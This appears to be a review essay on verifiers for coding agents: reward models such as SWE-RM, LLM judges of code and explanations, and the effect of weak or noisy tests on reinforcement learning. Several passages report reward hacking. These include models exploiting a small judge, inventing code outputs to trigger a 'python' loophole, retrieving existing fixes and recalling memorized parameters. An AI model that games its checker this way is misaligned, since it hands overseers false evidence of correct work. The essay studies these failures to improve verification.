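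They chose a 2:1 ratio of passing to failing attempts as the best overall. The ratio had a large effect on calibration but a small one on AUC and on picking. This would be expected if the verifier mostly learned how often attempts pass. At 1:8, 11% of the training attempts passed. A verifier that gave every attempt a score of 0.11 would have an ECE of 0.56 on Max, which passes 67% of the time. The measured ECE was 0.541.

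At 2:1, 67% of the training attempts passed, which is almost exactly Max's pass rate. The ratio may have done well because it was close to the pass rates of the agents in the evaluation. This doesn't explain everything, since the 2:1 verifier was better calibrated on Flash than on Max, even though Flash's pass rate is further from 67%. But if the explanation is mostly right, rescaling the scores would fix much of the miscalibration without retraining. The rescaling would need to be repeated as an agent improves, because its pass rate changes.

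### Combining the tests with the verifier

For the final verifier, Shum and colleagues compared three rewards: the tests alone, the verifier alone, and both combined. If s is the verifier's score, the combined reward is

- 1 + s if the tests pass
- s if the agent finishes but the tests fail
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

A passing attempt with a score of 0.2 gets a reward of 1.2, while a failing attempt with a score of 0.9 gets 0.9. Since the score s is never above 1, a failing attempt can't get a higher reward than a passing one. The verifier's score can therefore only affect the ranking of attempts with the same test result, and wrong code that passes the tests still gets a reward of at least 1.

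The verifier matters most when all 16 attempts at an issue fail, because the agent would then learn nothing from tests alone. With the combined reward, the agent learns from the differences in s, which is useful if nearly correct attempts get higher scores. But the method divides by the spread of the rewards, so scores that barely differ affect training as much as widely spread scores would, even though the differences may be mostly noise.

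An agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. Training with the verifier alone gave faster progress at first but worked less well later. Shum and colleagues also tested the agents on four other benchmarks.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
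|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and verifier | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 issues out of 500, with one attempt at each. The combined reward also scored highest on the other four benchmarks, which makes a fluke in the evaluation unlikely. But all five results seem to come from a single training run per reward, and a lucky run would raise all of them. The poorly calibrated verifier in the last row learned from only 5,000 attempts, all by Claude, so its failure, like verifier B's, doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

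Shum and colleagues attribute the gain to the verifier's finer-grained scores. It may also come from extra information in the verifier's training data, which included attempts by stronger agents. The agent trained on issues from two of the collections that had supplied the verifier's labels. If some issues were in both sets, the verifier had already learned from their test results, so the "verifier alone" training still relied on those tests indirectly.

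### How SWE-RM did on newer agents

Yao, Zeng and colleagues used SWE-RM as a baseline with two agents released after it. SWE-RM picked one of eight attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Its picks solved 61.6% of issues with Nemotron 3 Ultra and 67.6% with Qwen 3.6 27B, compared with 58.6% and 64.5% for random picks. At least one of the eight attempts passed on 76.2% and 78.6% of issues, respectively, so perfect picks would have improved on random ones by about 18 and 14 points. SWE-RM improved on them by about 3 points with each agent.

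The original gains of 8 to 10 points came from picking among 32 attempts, which explains some of the difference. The newer agents also used different tools from those in most of SWE-RM's evaluations, so their transcripts would have looked different. With Nemotron, picking among eight attempts did slightly worse than picking among four (62.2%), a pattern Shum and colleagues saw only in verifiers trained on too little data.

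### Calibration to the tests

Shum and colleagues use test results both as SWE-RM's training labels and to evaluate it. A low expected calibration error therefore means that about 90% of the attempts scored 0.9 pass the tests, not that 90% are correct. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that 18.6% of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified fail a stronger set of tests. If that share were the same at every score, an attempt scored 0.9 would have only about a 73% chance of passing the stronger tests. The benchmark's issues and fixes are also public, and in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI calls it increasingly contaminated.

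Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are noisy, but believe that a large and diverse dataset lets the verifier learn correctness anyway. This is plausible for isolated errors, such as a test that requires a typo and therefore fails a sensible solution. SWE-RM doesn't see the tests, so it will probably score that solution by how similar solutions did elsewhere, and could correctly rate it highly.

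However, more data won't remove errors that recur across projects. If test writers seldom try empty inputs, code that mishandles them will pass on thousands of issues, and the verifier will learn to accept it.

The verifier can also learn to give cheating high scores. *The Verification Horizon* reports that one Qwen model passed the tests in 60% of its attempts overall, but in 72% of those where it had retrieved an existing solution. A verifier that reads transcripts and learns from test results would tend to score such attempts higher. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that verifiers that don't run code can also respond to style instead of function. This matters especially in reinforcement learning, because the agent writes much of the text the verifier reads.

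Better labels would help with some of this. The Qwen Team, which includes several of SWE-RM's developers, built a model that judges whether a task's tests match its instructions. Measured against human annotations, its best version approved 87% of the well-matched tasks, and 76% of the tasks it approved were well matched. Training an agent only on tasks that passed this kind of check improved its results on two benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

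### Comparisons with human decisions

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tested whether verifiers trained on test results can predict what developers do with an agent's code. In records of real work with the OpenHands coding agent, they looked at whether developers merged the proposed change and at code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged version.

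Verifiers trained only on test results had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting merging and 0.45 for predicting survival, slightly worse than chance. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that passing tests is misaligned with real-world outcomes. They compare these figures with 0.64 to 0.69 for verifiers trained on real-world data, but that range leaves out the weaker versions, which scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

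The conclusion goes further than the evidence. These verifiers were also poor at predicting test results, so they provide little evidence about whether those results predict merging. On SWE-bench Verified, their AUC was 0.59. On issues where some attempts passed and others failed, they picked a passing attempt 45.6% of the time, while a random pick would have succeeded 57.9% of the time. They were trained on only 4,238 attempts, and Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained with so few labels were unreliable.

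The outcomes are also imperfect measures of correct code. Several conversations can contribute to one change, and all of them get the same merge label. A developer may fix the agent's mistakes before merging. Code survival handles this better, but correct lines can be deleted when the plan changes.

SWE-RM, trained on 100,000 test results, might still predict human decisions fairly well, but no comparison of it with human review appears to have been published. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a small set of suitable data. Human raters reached a consensus on whether each of 115 patches was valid, and they had agreed unanimously on 81 of them before any discussion.

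The 90 patches that Shen and colleagues used would make an even sharper test. All of them pass the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 are wrong according to stronger tests and a later review of the labels. Claude models that could run code and had not been trained on these labels accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. SWE-RM's AUC on the 90 patches should be close to 0.5 if it has learned only what the original tests check, and higher if it has learned something more general about correct code, as Shum and colleagues hope.

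## Language-model judges of code and explanations compared with machine verdicts

Most people who use a language model to review code prompt a general-purpose model and ask whether the code is right, rather than first training a model on test results as SWE-RM's developers did. Running tests on the same code shows how far to trust the model's answer. Explanations of code are harder to check because they can't be run.

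### Eight older judges

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, compared the verdicts of eight language models with test results on 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. Each judge saw the task description and the function, but no tests or reference solution.

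The tests came from CoderEval, a benchmark of 460 programming tasks. Crupi and colleagues first dropped 59 tasks whose reference solution failed the tests, then 27 whose tests accepted a function that was empty or only returned a default value such as 0.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of functions on which the judge and the tests agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts. If both accept half of the functions, c is 0.5, and agreement on 60% gives a kappa of 0.2. The table shows the results when the judge was prompted to reason step by step.

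| Judge | Kappa, Java | Kappa, Python |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.21 | 0.10 |

GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the Java functions that passed their tests, but also 50% of those that failed. In Python, it accepted 46% of the functions that passed and 35% of those that failed. All eight models tested are long out of date, so these scores are mostly of historical interest.

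Crupi and colleagues also conclude that the judges underrate human-written code and overrate model-written code. Their measure subtracts the share of functions that pass the tests from the share that the judge accepts. But they had excluded every task whose human-written function failed the tests, so all the remaining human-written functions pass and the measure cannot be positive for them. GPT-4-turbo did accept only 53% of the human-written Java functions, compared with 72% of all passing Java functions. That may be because the human-written functions cover every task, including the hard ones that the models failed.

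### Where the judges and the tests disagreed

Crupi and colleagues read 15 wrongly accepted and 15 wrongly rejected functions for each judge to find out why the verdicts differed. In 37% of the wrong acceptances, the judge had overlooked faulty behavior, such as a missing null check that the description asked for. In 32%, the judge couldn't see other parts of the project that a correct solution needed. In 27%, the description was ambiguous, so a function could fit a reasonable reading of it and still fail the tests.

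In 33% of the wrong rejections, the judge invented a fault, either by criticizing statements that weren't in the function or by claiming that the function ignored a requirement it met. Another 19% came from misreading a statement. These percentages pool all eight judges, including several whose verdicts were close to random, so a stronger judge could have a different mix of errors.

In a few of the supposed wrong rejections, the judge had correctly rejected a faulty function that passed its tests. Such cases limit how often an accurate judge can agree with the tests, as wrong labels can on LeanPRM-Bench. If 50 of 100 functions pass their tests but five of those 50 are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with the tests on only 95% of the functions and appears to reject 10% of correct code. A worse judge that misses the same faults as the tests can score higher. Crupi and colleagues read only disagreements,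 so they would not have found faulty functions that both the judge and the tests accepted.

They also tested whether GPT-4-turbo's correct acceptances reflected any understanding. They took functions that it and GPT-3.5-turbo had both rightly accepted and made two copies of each, one with a small random bug and one with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies, but also 21% of the harmless Java copies and 36% of the harmless Python ones. Its verdicts clearly reflected something in the code, but it did much worse on the original faulty functions, which suggests that random bugs are easier to spot than the mistakes models make when they write code.

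### Current models on mistakes that agents missed

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (November 2026) had ten coding agents work through chains of 20 requests on real Python projects, with hidden tests after each request. From each agent, they took 109 implementations that it had submitted as finished but that failed the hidden tests, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. Each of the ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations.

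On average, the models were right 53% of the time, while accepting every implementation would have scored 50%. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were strict, rejecting 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

On an evenly split set like this one, kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 53% corresponds to 0.06. The best of the ten models reached at most 0.15, which is below GPT-4-turbo's score on Java. The agents had usually run their own tests before submitting, so the remaining faults were ones a capable model had already missed. The lower scores therefore don't mean that judges have become worse. The result is a good estimate of how much a second model adds after the first has checked its own work, but not of how well current models judge code in general.

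A verdict from the hidden tests was more useful. When the agent received one outside message after each failed request saying that verification had failed, the share of chains that ended with all tests passing rose from 51% to 59%. When Cuadron and Gupta added false alarms, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered that share by at most two points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. The strict reviewers also reject about half of correct code, and unlike the hidden tests, they miss many of the real faults.

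Models do far better when the question is narrower. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet correctly judged 94.7% of refactorings, which are changes meant to leave a program's behavior the same, and GPT-5.4 correctly judged 93.8%. The model can compare the changed program with the original. A verdict that the behavior has changed must also come with a test that compiles and exposes the difference, so the verdict can be checked by running the test.

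### When the judge has to give reasons

Asking for reasons without checking them can make a judge worse. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 small programming tasks. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third for an explanation and a fix. The more elaborate prompts led the models to reject correct code more often. The longest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have informed the verdict. Asking for a fix may have made the models expect a fault.

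Jin and Chen filter a model's objections to code by running both the original function and the model's corrected version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests consistent with the task description. The objection has solid support if the fix passes a test that the original fails, but if the original passes every test, the model probably invented the fault.

A model can also give false reasons for a correct verdict. In *Solver to System* (2026), an expert read ten justifications in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had correctly called a corrupted equation solver invalid. Four of them made false claims about the code, but all ten would count as successes in an agreement rate.

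### Why explanations are harder to anchor

Crupi and colleagues also had models judge summaries of code, and compared their judgments with human ratings because they had no machine verdict. Nine people rated 1,163 summaries from 1 to 5, with three people rating each summary. On content adequacy (how much of the relevant information a summary includes), GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human rating was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, on a scale like kappa's. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python.

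That is far better than the same model did on correctness, but the two results measure different things, since a summary can cover everything and still get a detail wrong. The raters gave GPT-4-turbo's own Java summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5 for adequacy. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) checked the individual statements in comments that GPT-4 had written for other Java code and found that about a fifth of the comments contained a false statement.

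A test can't evaluate a sentence about the code until someone has turned the sentence into a prediction. Take this function:

```
def squeeze(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if not out or x != out[-1]:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

Suppose a model explains `squeeze` as "removes repeated values from a list, keeping the first copy of each". If that were right, `squeeze([1, 1, 2])` would return [1, 2], which it does. But `squeeze([1, 2, 1])` would also return [1, 2], and it actually returns [1, 2, 1], so the explanation is false. The function compares each value only with the last one it kept, so it removes only adjacent repeats.

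The failed test doesn't show whether to correct the code or the explanation. If the author meant to remove every repeat, the explanation describes the intention correctly and the code has a bug. Tests also can't catch false explanations that imply nothing about outputs. If the model had written that `squeeze` keeps the values in a hash table, no input would reveal the mistake.

### Tests written from explanations

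Kang and colleagues automated this translation and called it document testing. A model takes a comment, without the body of the code, and extracts statements of the form "when this condition holds, the method does that". It then writes three tests for each statement. According to one comment, a table lookup returns null if the column name is unknown. The test failed because the method raises an error instead. The test used an empty table, so the row name was unknown too, and the failure alone doesn't show which name caused the error.

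Document testing worked only moderately well. On comments written by GPT-3.5, one cutoff on the test results removed 46% of the inaccurate comments while keeping 72% of the accurate ones. A random filter that kept 72% of all comments would have removed 28% of the inaccurate ones. These figures exclude comments that misstated the developer's intention or referred to code that didn't exist, because tests mostly can't detect such errors. When GPT-3.5 was asked directly whether a comment matched the code, its answers had no significant relationship with the comment's accuracy.

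Many test failures come from bad tests rather than bad comments. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka et al., 2026) deals with this by having the model also write a new version of the function from its documentation alone. The tool reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on the new version, and no test does the reverse. In one example, the documentation described the Java method `startsWithAny` as case-insensitive. A test that checked whether "HELLO World!" starts with "hell" failed on the real code and passed on the new version. The developers later confirmed that the documentation was wrong.

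They evaluated the tool on 71 methods whose developers had corrected the documentation, along with the corrected versions.

| Method | Reports that were right | False documentation found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly (four prompts) | 53–59% | 29–67% |
| Tests from the documentation | 60% | 59% |
| Tests plus rewritten code | 88% | 21% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but also about two-thirds of the real finds. In the false alarms that Kiecker and colleagues examined, the test and the rewritten code were based on the same wrong assumption about something the documentation didn't specify. The same model had written both, so their errors weren't independent.

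False documentation is also rarer in practice than in a balanced test set. When Kiecker and colleagues made it one case in ten, only 39% of the reports were right. When they ran a weaker model on nine open-source projects, 30 of its 74 reports were right. They sent the 13 most important to the projects' developers, and ten of those have since been fixed. In at least one case the fault was in the code, where a random-number method crashed on some values that its documentation correctly said it should handle.

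Most other recent work takes the documentation as correct and looks for bugs in the code. The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) looks for properties that developers claim their code has, such as "no value appears twice in the output", and tests them on many generated inputs. *PBT-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents write such tests from documentation alone. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) instructs the agent to check that the developers actually claim the property, since a model can easily test one that it merely assumed.

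Little work uses executed tests to judge explanations. Nobody appears to have used the results to train or calibrate a verifier of explanations, the way SWE-RM uses test results for code.

### Explanations that carry a checker's verdict

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to tie explanations to a checker during training. Their models process a problem, then an explanation, then a short claim such as "Lean accepts this proof". A simple classifier reads the model's internal states over the words of the explanation, averages them, and predicts the checker's verdict. Training minimizes

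L = L_LM + λ₁ L_claim + λ₂ L_cons

where the three terms are the errors in predicting the next word, in the claim, and in the classifier's prediction. The last term pushes the model to store the verdict in its internal states while it processes the explanation.

In the Lean experiment, GPT-2 trained on 1,000 short proofs that Lean had accepted or rejected. The classifier's accuracy was 100%, against about 50% without the extra term. But the explanations came from prepared sets of sentences, some for accepted proofs and some for rejected ones, so their wording revealed the verdict. When Ananthula and Kumarappan paired a valid proof with an explanation of why it fails, the classifier predicted failure every time, because it had learned to read the explanation rather than check the proof. The model's own claim about the proof was right only 64% of the time.

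For code, the checker supplied 12 facts about each function, such as its running time. The classifier recovered them with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 28.6% without the extra term. But in a manual review of 20 explanations, none described the function's behavior correctly. Given selection sort, which takes time proportional to n², the model labeled the running time correctly but wrote that the code "computes the sum of a list with a single pass".

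This is possible because a language model's internal state at each word can hold information from everything before it, including the code. A classifier can therefore find "n²" in the states at the words "sum of a list", even though a reader couldn't find it in the words themselves. Even if the words gave the right verdict, the model might have reached it from the code alone and then written an explanation to fit.

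Ananthula and Kumarappan call the gap structural, and increasing the weight of the classifier's term up to 10,000-fold didn't improve the text. But they had deliberately trained the model on code paired with mismatched explanations, so it learned to write unrelated prose. The experiment shows that the extra term doesn't repair bad explanations, but not that a model trained on accurate explanations would write false ones.

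In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found a related weakness in explanations of a model's internal states. One way to score such an explanation is by how well a second model reconstructs the state from it. With one released system, the reconstructions were well above chance but depended on as few as 2% of the explanation's specific claims, and replacing a claim with a false one often left the reconstruction unchanged.

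Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest using reinforcement learning to reward the claims the model actually writes. For code, tests derived from each sentence could provide that reward. The reward would need to measure both how much an explanation predicts and how often its predictions fail. Otherwise the safest explanation of `squeeze` would be "processes a list and returns the result", which no test can refute.

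## What weak test suites do to verdicts and to the models trained on them

This function should return the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string.

```
def longest_caps(s):
    best = run = 0
    for c in s:
        if c.isupper():
            run += 1
        else:
            best = run
            run = 0
    if run > 0:
        best = run
    return best
```

Suppose the test suite has three inputs, "abCDE", "aBcDEF" and "xYz", with expected outputs 3, 3 and 1. The function passes all three tests, but on "ABCdE" it returns 1 instead of 3 because each new run replaces `best` even when it is shorter. The longest run comes last in all three tests, so exposing the fault requires a fuller suite.

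Unlike a random error, this mistake will recur every time the thin suite runs on the program. If a checker reverses the correct verdict at random 20% of the time, a wrong program passes in 20% of attempts and a correct one in 80%, so over many attempts a model in training still gets more reward for correct code. With the three tests above, `longest_caps` always gets the same reward as a correct program, regardless of the number of attempts.

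### How often wrong code passes

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode. There, 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones failed LeetCode's tests.

They also compared ways of generating tests on 270 contest problems, each with about 41 incorrect human submissions. The table gives the results with 50 tests per problem.

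| How the tests were made | Wrong submissions caught | Problems with every wrong submission caught |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes inputs and outputs (TestChain) | 68% | 12% |
| Variations on existing inputs (EvalPlus) | 71% | 15% |
| Random inputs, outputs from a correct program | 81% | 17% |
| A model first studies human solutions (SAGA) | 91% | 33% |

SAGA is their own method. It uses both correct and incorrect submissions, so part of its lead may come from access to the kind of mistake it has to catch. A version that used only correct solutions still caught 88%.

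Adding more tests of the same kind helps less and less, because they tend to catch the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues approximate this by treating n tests as equivalent to

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between tests. If each test has a 20% chance of catching a mistake, 50 independent tests would almost certainly catch it. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 tests are worth about 8.5 independent ones and catch it 85% of the time, and no number of tests gets past 89%. This ceiling isn't a strict law, since random inputs will eventually expose any fault that they can trigger at all. But the measured detection rate did level off well below 100%, presumably because the generator rarely produced the odd inputs on which the remaining programs fail.

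Maintainers may also reject code that passes its tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for noise in their decisions. The Decoder reports that four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes. Shen and colleagues report that a much smaller share of passing patches, 18.6%, fail stronger tests. Some of the difference is probably working code that maintainers didn't want for other reasons, such as style. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

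### How often correct code fails

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behavior that the problem description did not mention. OpenAI deliberately chose a sample that favors bad problems, but the 82 flawed ones are 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 problems are fine.

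One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that lacks a function by that name fails before any test runs. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one.

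Tests like these can reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and in its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI later found similar flaws outside SWE-bench Verified. It says they arise because developers write the tests in a proposed change to validate that change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do.

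### A preregistered comparison of thin and fuller suites

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training on such errors harms a model. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. The reward used either these original tests or only the tests from MBPP+, a separate project that supplies about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else stayed the same, with 400 training steps and five runs per reward.

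Zhang registered the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the results:

- Would training on the original tests cost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on new tasks, without false positives becoming more common during training?
- Could a cheap check before training predict which tasks would reward wrong code?
- Would rewarded false positives concentrate on the tasks that this check had flagged?

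Both in the check and during training, an attempt is a false positive if it passes a task's original MBPP tests but fails its MBPP+ tests. For the check, the untrained model attempts each task 16 times. A task's leakiness is the share of false positives among the attempts that pass the original tests.

The answer to all three questions was yes. On 292 new tasks graded with the fuller test suites, the model trained on MBPP+ scored 0.20 points higher, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. On leaky training tasks, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Zhang then repeated the experiment with two more models.

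| | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of leakiness with rewarded false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on leaky tasks, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| False positives that were really wrong code | 48% | 45% | 63% |

Training improved accuracy on new tasks by only about two points in total, so even with the bound of 0.75 points, the original tests could still have reduced the model's gain by around a third. They clearly inflated the training score, which was 8.4 points higher than with MBPP+.

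The last row of the table comes from an audit that Zhang labels exploratory. For Qwen, the audit checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives against written rules that a person approved task by task. The share judged to be actually wrong code was 69% under the first version of the rules and fell to 48% as later versions allowed more exceptions. The uncertainty is wide, from 36% to 61%. In most of the remaining cases, the program failed because of a faulty MBPP+ test, an ambiguous task or a time limit.

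One of these tasks is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters. MBPP+ took the expected outputs from a reference solution with the same fault as `longest_caps`, so 48 of the 102 tests have wrong expected outputs. The expected output for "Aaa", for example, is 0. Another task is to remove names that start with a lowercase letter, but its reference solution also removes names like "McDonald" that have a capital later on, so code that follows the description fails 38 of 111 tests. The tests for the held-out tasks came from the same kind of source, and errors in them could hide part of a real difference between the two rewards.

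The share of false positives stayed roughly flat over the 400 steps. This is a little surprising, because in about 12% of the groups where at least one of Qwen's eight attempts passed, every passing attempt was a false positive, so training on those groups rewarded only false positives. A preregistered 800-step run with the other two models also showed no growth in the share, although the Llama part would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

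Zhang argues that the thin suite selects mistakes the model already makes rather than teaching it new ones. The untrained models support this, because for 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the same wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models' false positives. Zhang limits the claim to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and training runs of this length.

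### Training with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained on MBPP, but they treated the original tests as correct and corrupted the results at random. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a probability p that every test result for every attempt at it was reversed. Without errors, Qwen3-8B reached an average reward of 0.890 on 90 validation problems. It stayed within one point of that with p up to 20%, lost two points at 30%, and did much worse at 40%. The interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't establish a safe level of noise, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge.

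The model copes because only differences within a group of attempts matter, as in JURY-RL. If A is an attempt's advantage, meaning how far it scores above or below its group, a complete reversal turns A into −A. On average the model therefore receives

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

which at 20% is 60% of the correct signal, still pointing in the right direction.

The claim in the title is based on a mild kind of error, though. Plesner and colleagues also tried reversing results separately for each attempt or each test, at a rate of 10%. The best reward fell from 0.900 to 0.864 and 0.854, respectively, while reversing whole groups at the same rate gave 0.891. One likely reason is that when all eight attempts are correct, reversing the whole group leaves them tied, so the model learns nothing. Reversing only one makes a correct program the worst in its group, so training pushes the model away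 from it. The researchers ran each of the harsher settings only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The next experiment replaced execution with a model that reads the code and predicts each test result. With a 30B judge, the best reward was 0.871. With a 4B judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The model being trained appears to have learned to exploit the judge, but each judge had only one run, and nobody identified the exploit.

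### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, a task where software can always check the true answer. With an error-free reward, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then deliberately made the checker wrong in specific ways that models could exploit.

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
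|---|---|
| Rejects or accepts at random, at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

"Certainly" and "python" have such different effects because of the habits that come with them. A response that opens with "Certainly" usually does the arithmetic properly. To use "python", the model started writing code that nothing executed and inventing the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging the true advantage of all responses that contain a phrase. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average mostly led to a plateau. Rare phrases with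 a negative average tended to die out.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the harm to the models. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet the models trained with it ended up worse. At the other extreme, one checker rejected every answer in English, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

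Zhang found, as did Plesner and colleagues, that a model can learn from a reward that is often wrong, but the effect depends on the kind of error. Random errors weaken the signal, but correct code still scores higher on average. The persistent errors in MBPP give one particular wrong program the same reward as a correct one, but usually on a single task, since knowing that `longest_caps` passes doesn't help with the next problem. An exploitable error rewards the same behavior on every task, so training can reinforce it as a general strategy. This probably explains why MBPP's false positives did little visible harm while the "python" loophole ruined a model. It also means that weak tests are a greater risk with larger agents, which can find general tricks such as looking up the original fix.

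### Choosing training data with tests or with a judge

Tests also determine which examples a model is trained on. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a 7B model on 70,000 synthetic solutions and a fixed set of other data, varying how they selected the solutions.

Requiring a solution to pass two model-written tests instead of one raised average accuracy by three points. Requiring three or four lowered it again, apparently because the stricter filter removed more of the hard problems. Improving the tests helped more reliably than requiring more passes. Accuracy was three points higher when the model writing the tests could see a candidate solution and had to target edge cases than when it worked from the description alone. Designing tests to make at least one of several candidates fail added another point.

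Gureja and colleagues also had programmers review 300 solutions, 200 that the basic tests had accepted and 100 that they had rejected. The programmers considered only 21% of the test suites both correct and complete, and 54% correct but missing cases. Of the rejected solutions, 49% passed tests that junior programmers wrote. The synthetic and expert tests agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.07). If the 49% and the kappa refer to the same expert tests, only about 57% of the accepted solutions passed them. In that case the basic tests barely separated good code from bad, and it's not surprising that adding more of them stopped helping.

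When GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged solutions by reading them instead of running tests, models trained on the solutions they chose did about as well as models trained on solutions that passed the better, edge-case tests. The judges and the tests overlapped on only about a third of their selections, which suggests that they catch different things and that combining them could help.

Correctness still mattered. Gureja and colleagues compared training on passing solutions with training on failing solutions to the same problems, and the passing solutions gave results three points higher.

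### Judges that inspect the tests and the agent's work

*The Verification Horizon* adds two judges to the tests. One is the Qwen Team's filter for training tasks, which explores the repository and runs commands to check whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. In the table, precision is the share of judge-approved tasks that people also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the judge also approved. Each version's verdict is the majority of three votes.

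| Version of the judge | Clear instructions, precision / recall | Matching tests, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 96% / 92% | 73% / 77% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 86% | 79% / 79% |
| With examples and the reference fix | 100% / 83% | 76% / 87% |

Matching is the harder question. The recall figures are consistent with a sample containing only 47 well-matched tasks. If so, the last two rows differ by four tasks, so the comparison between versions is weak, but the overall level is probably about right.

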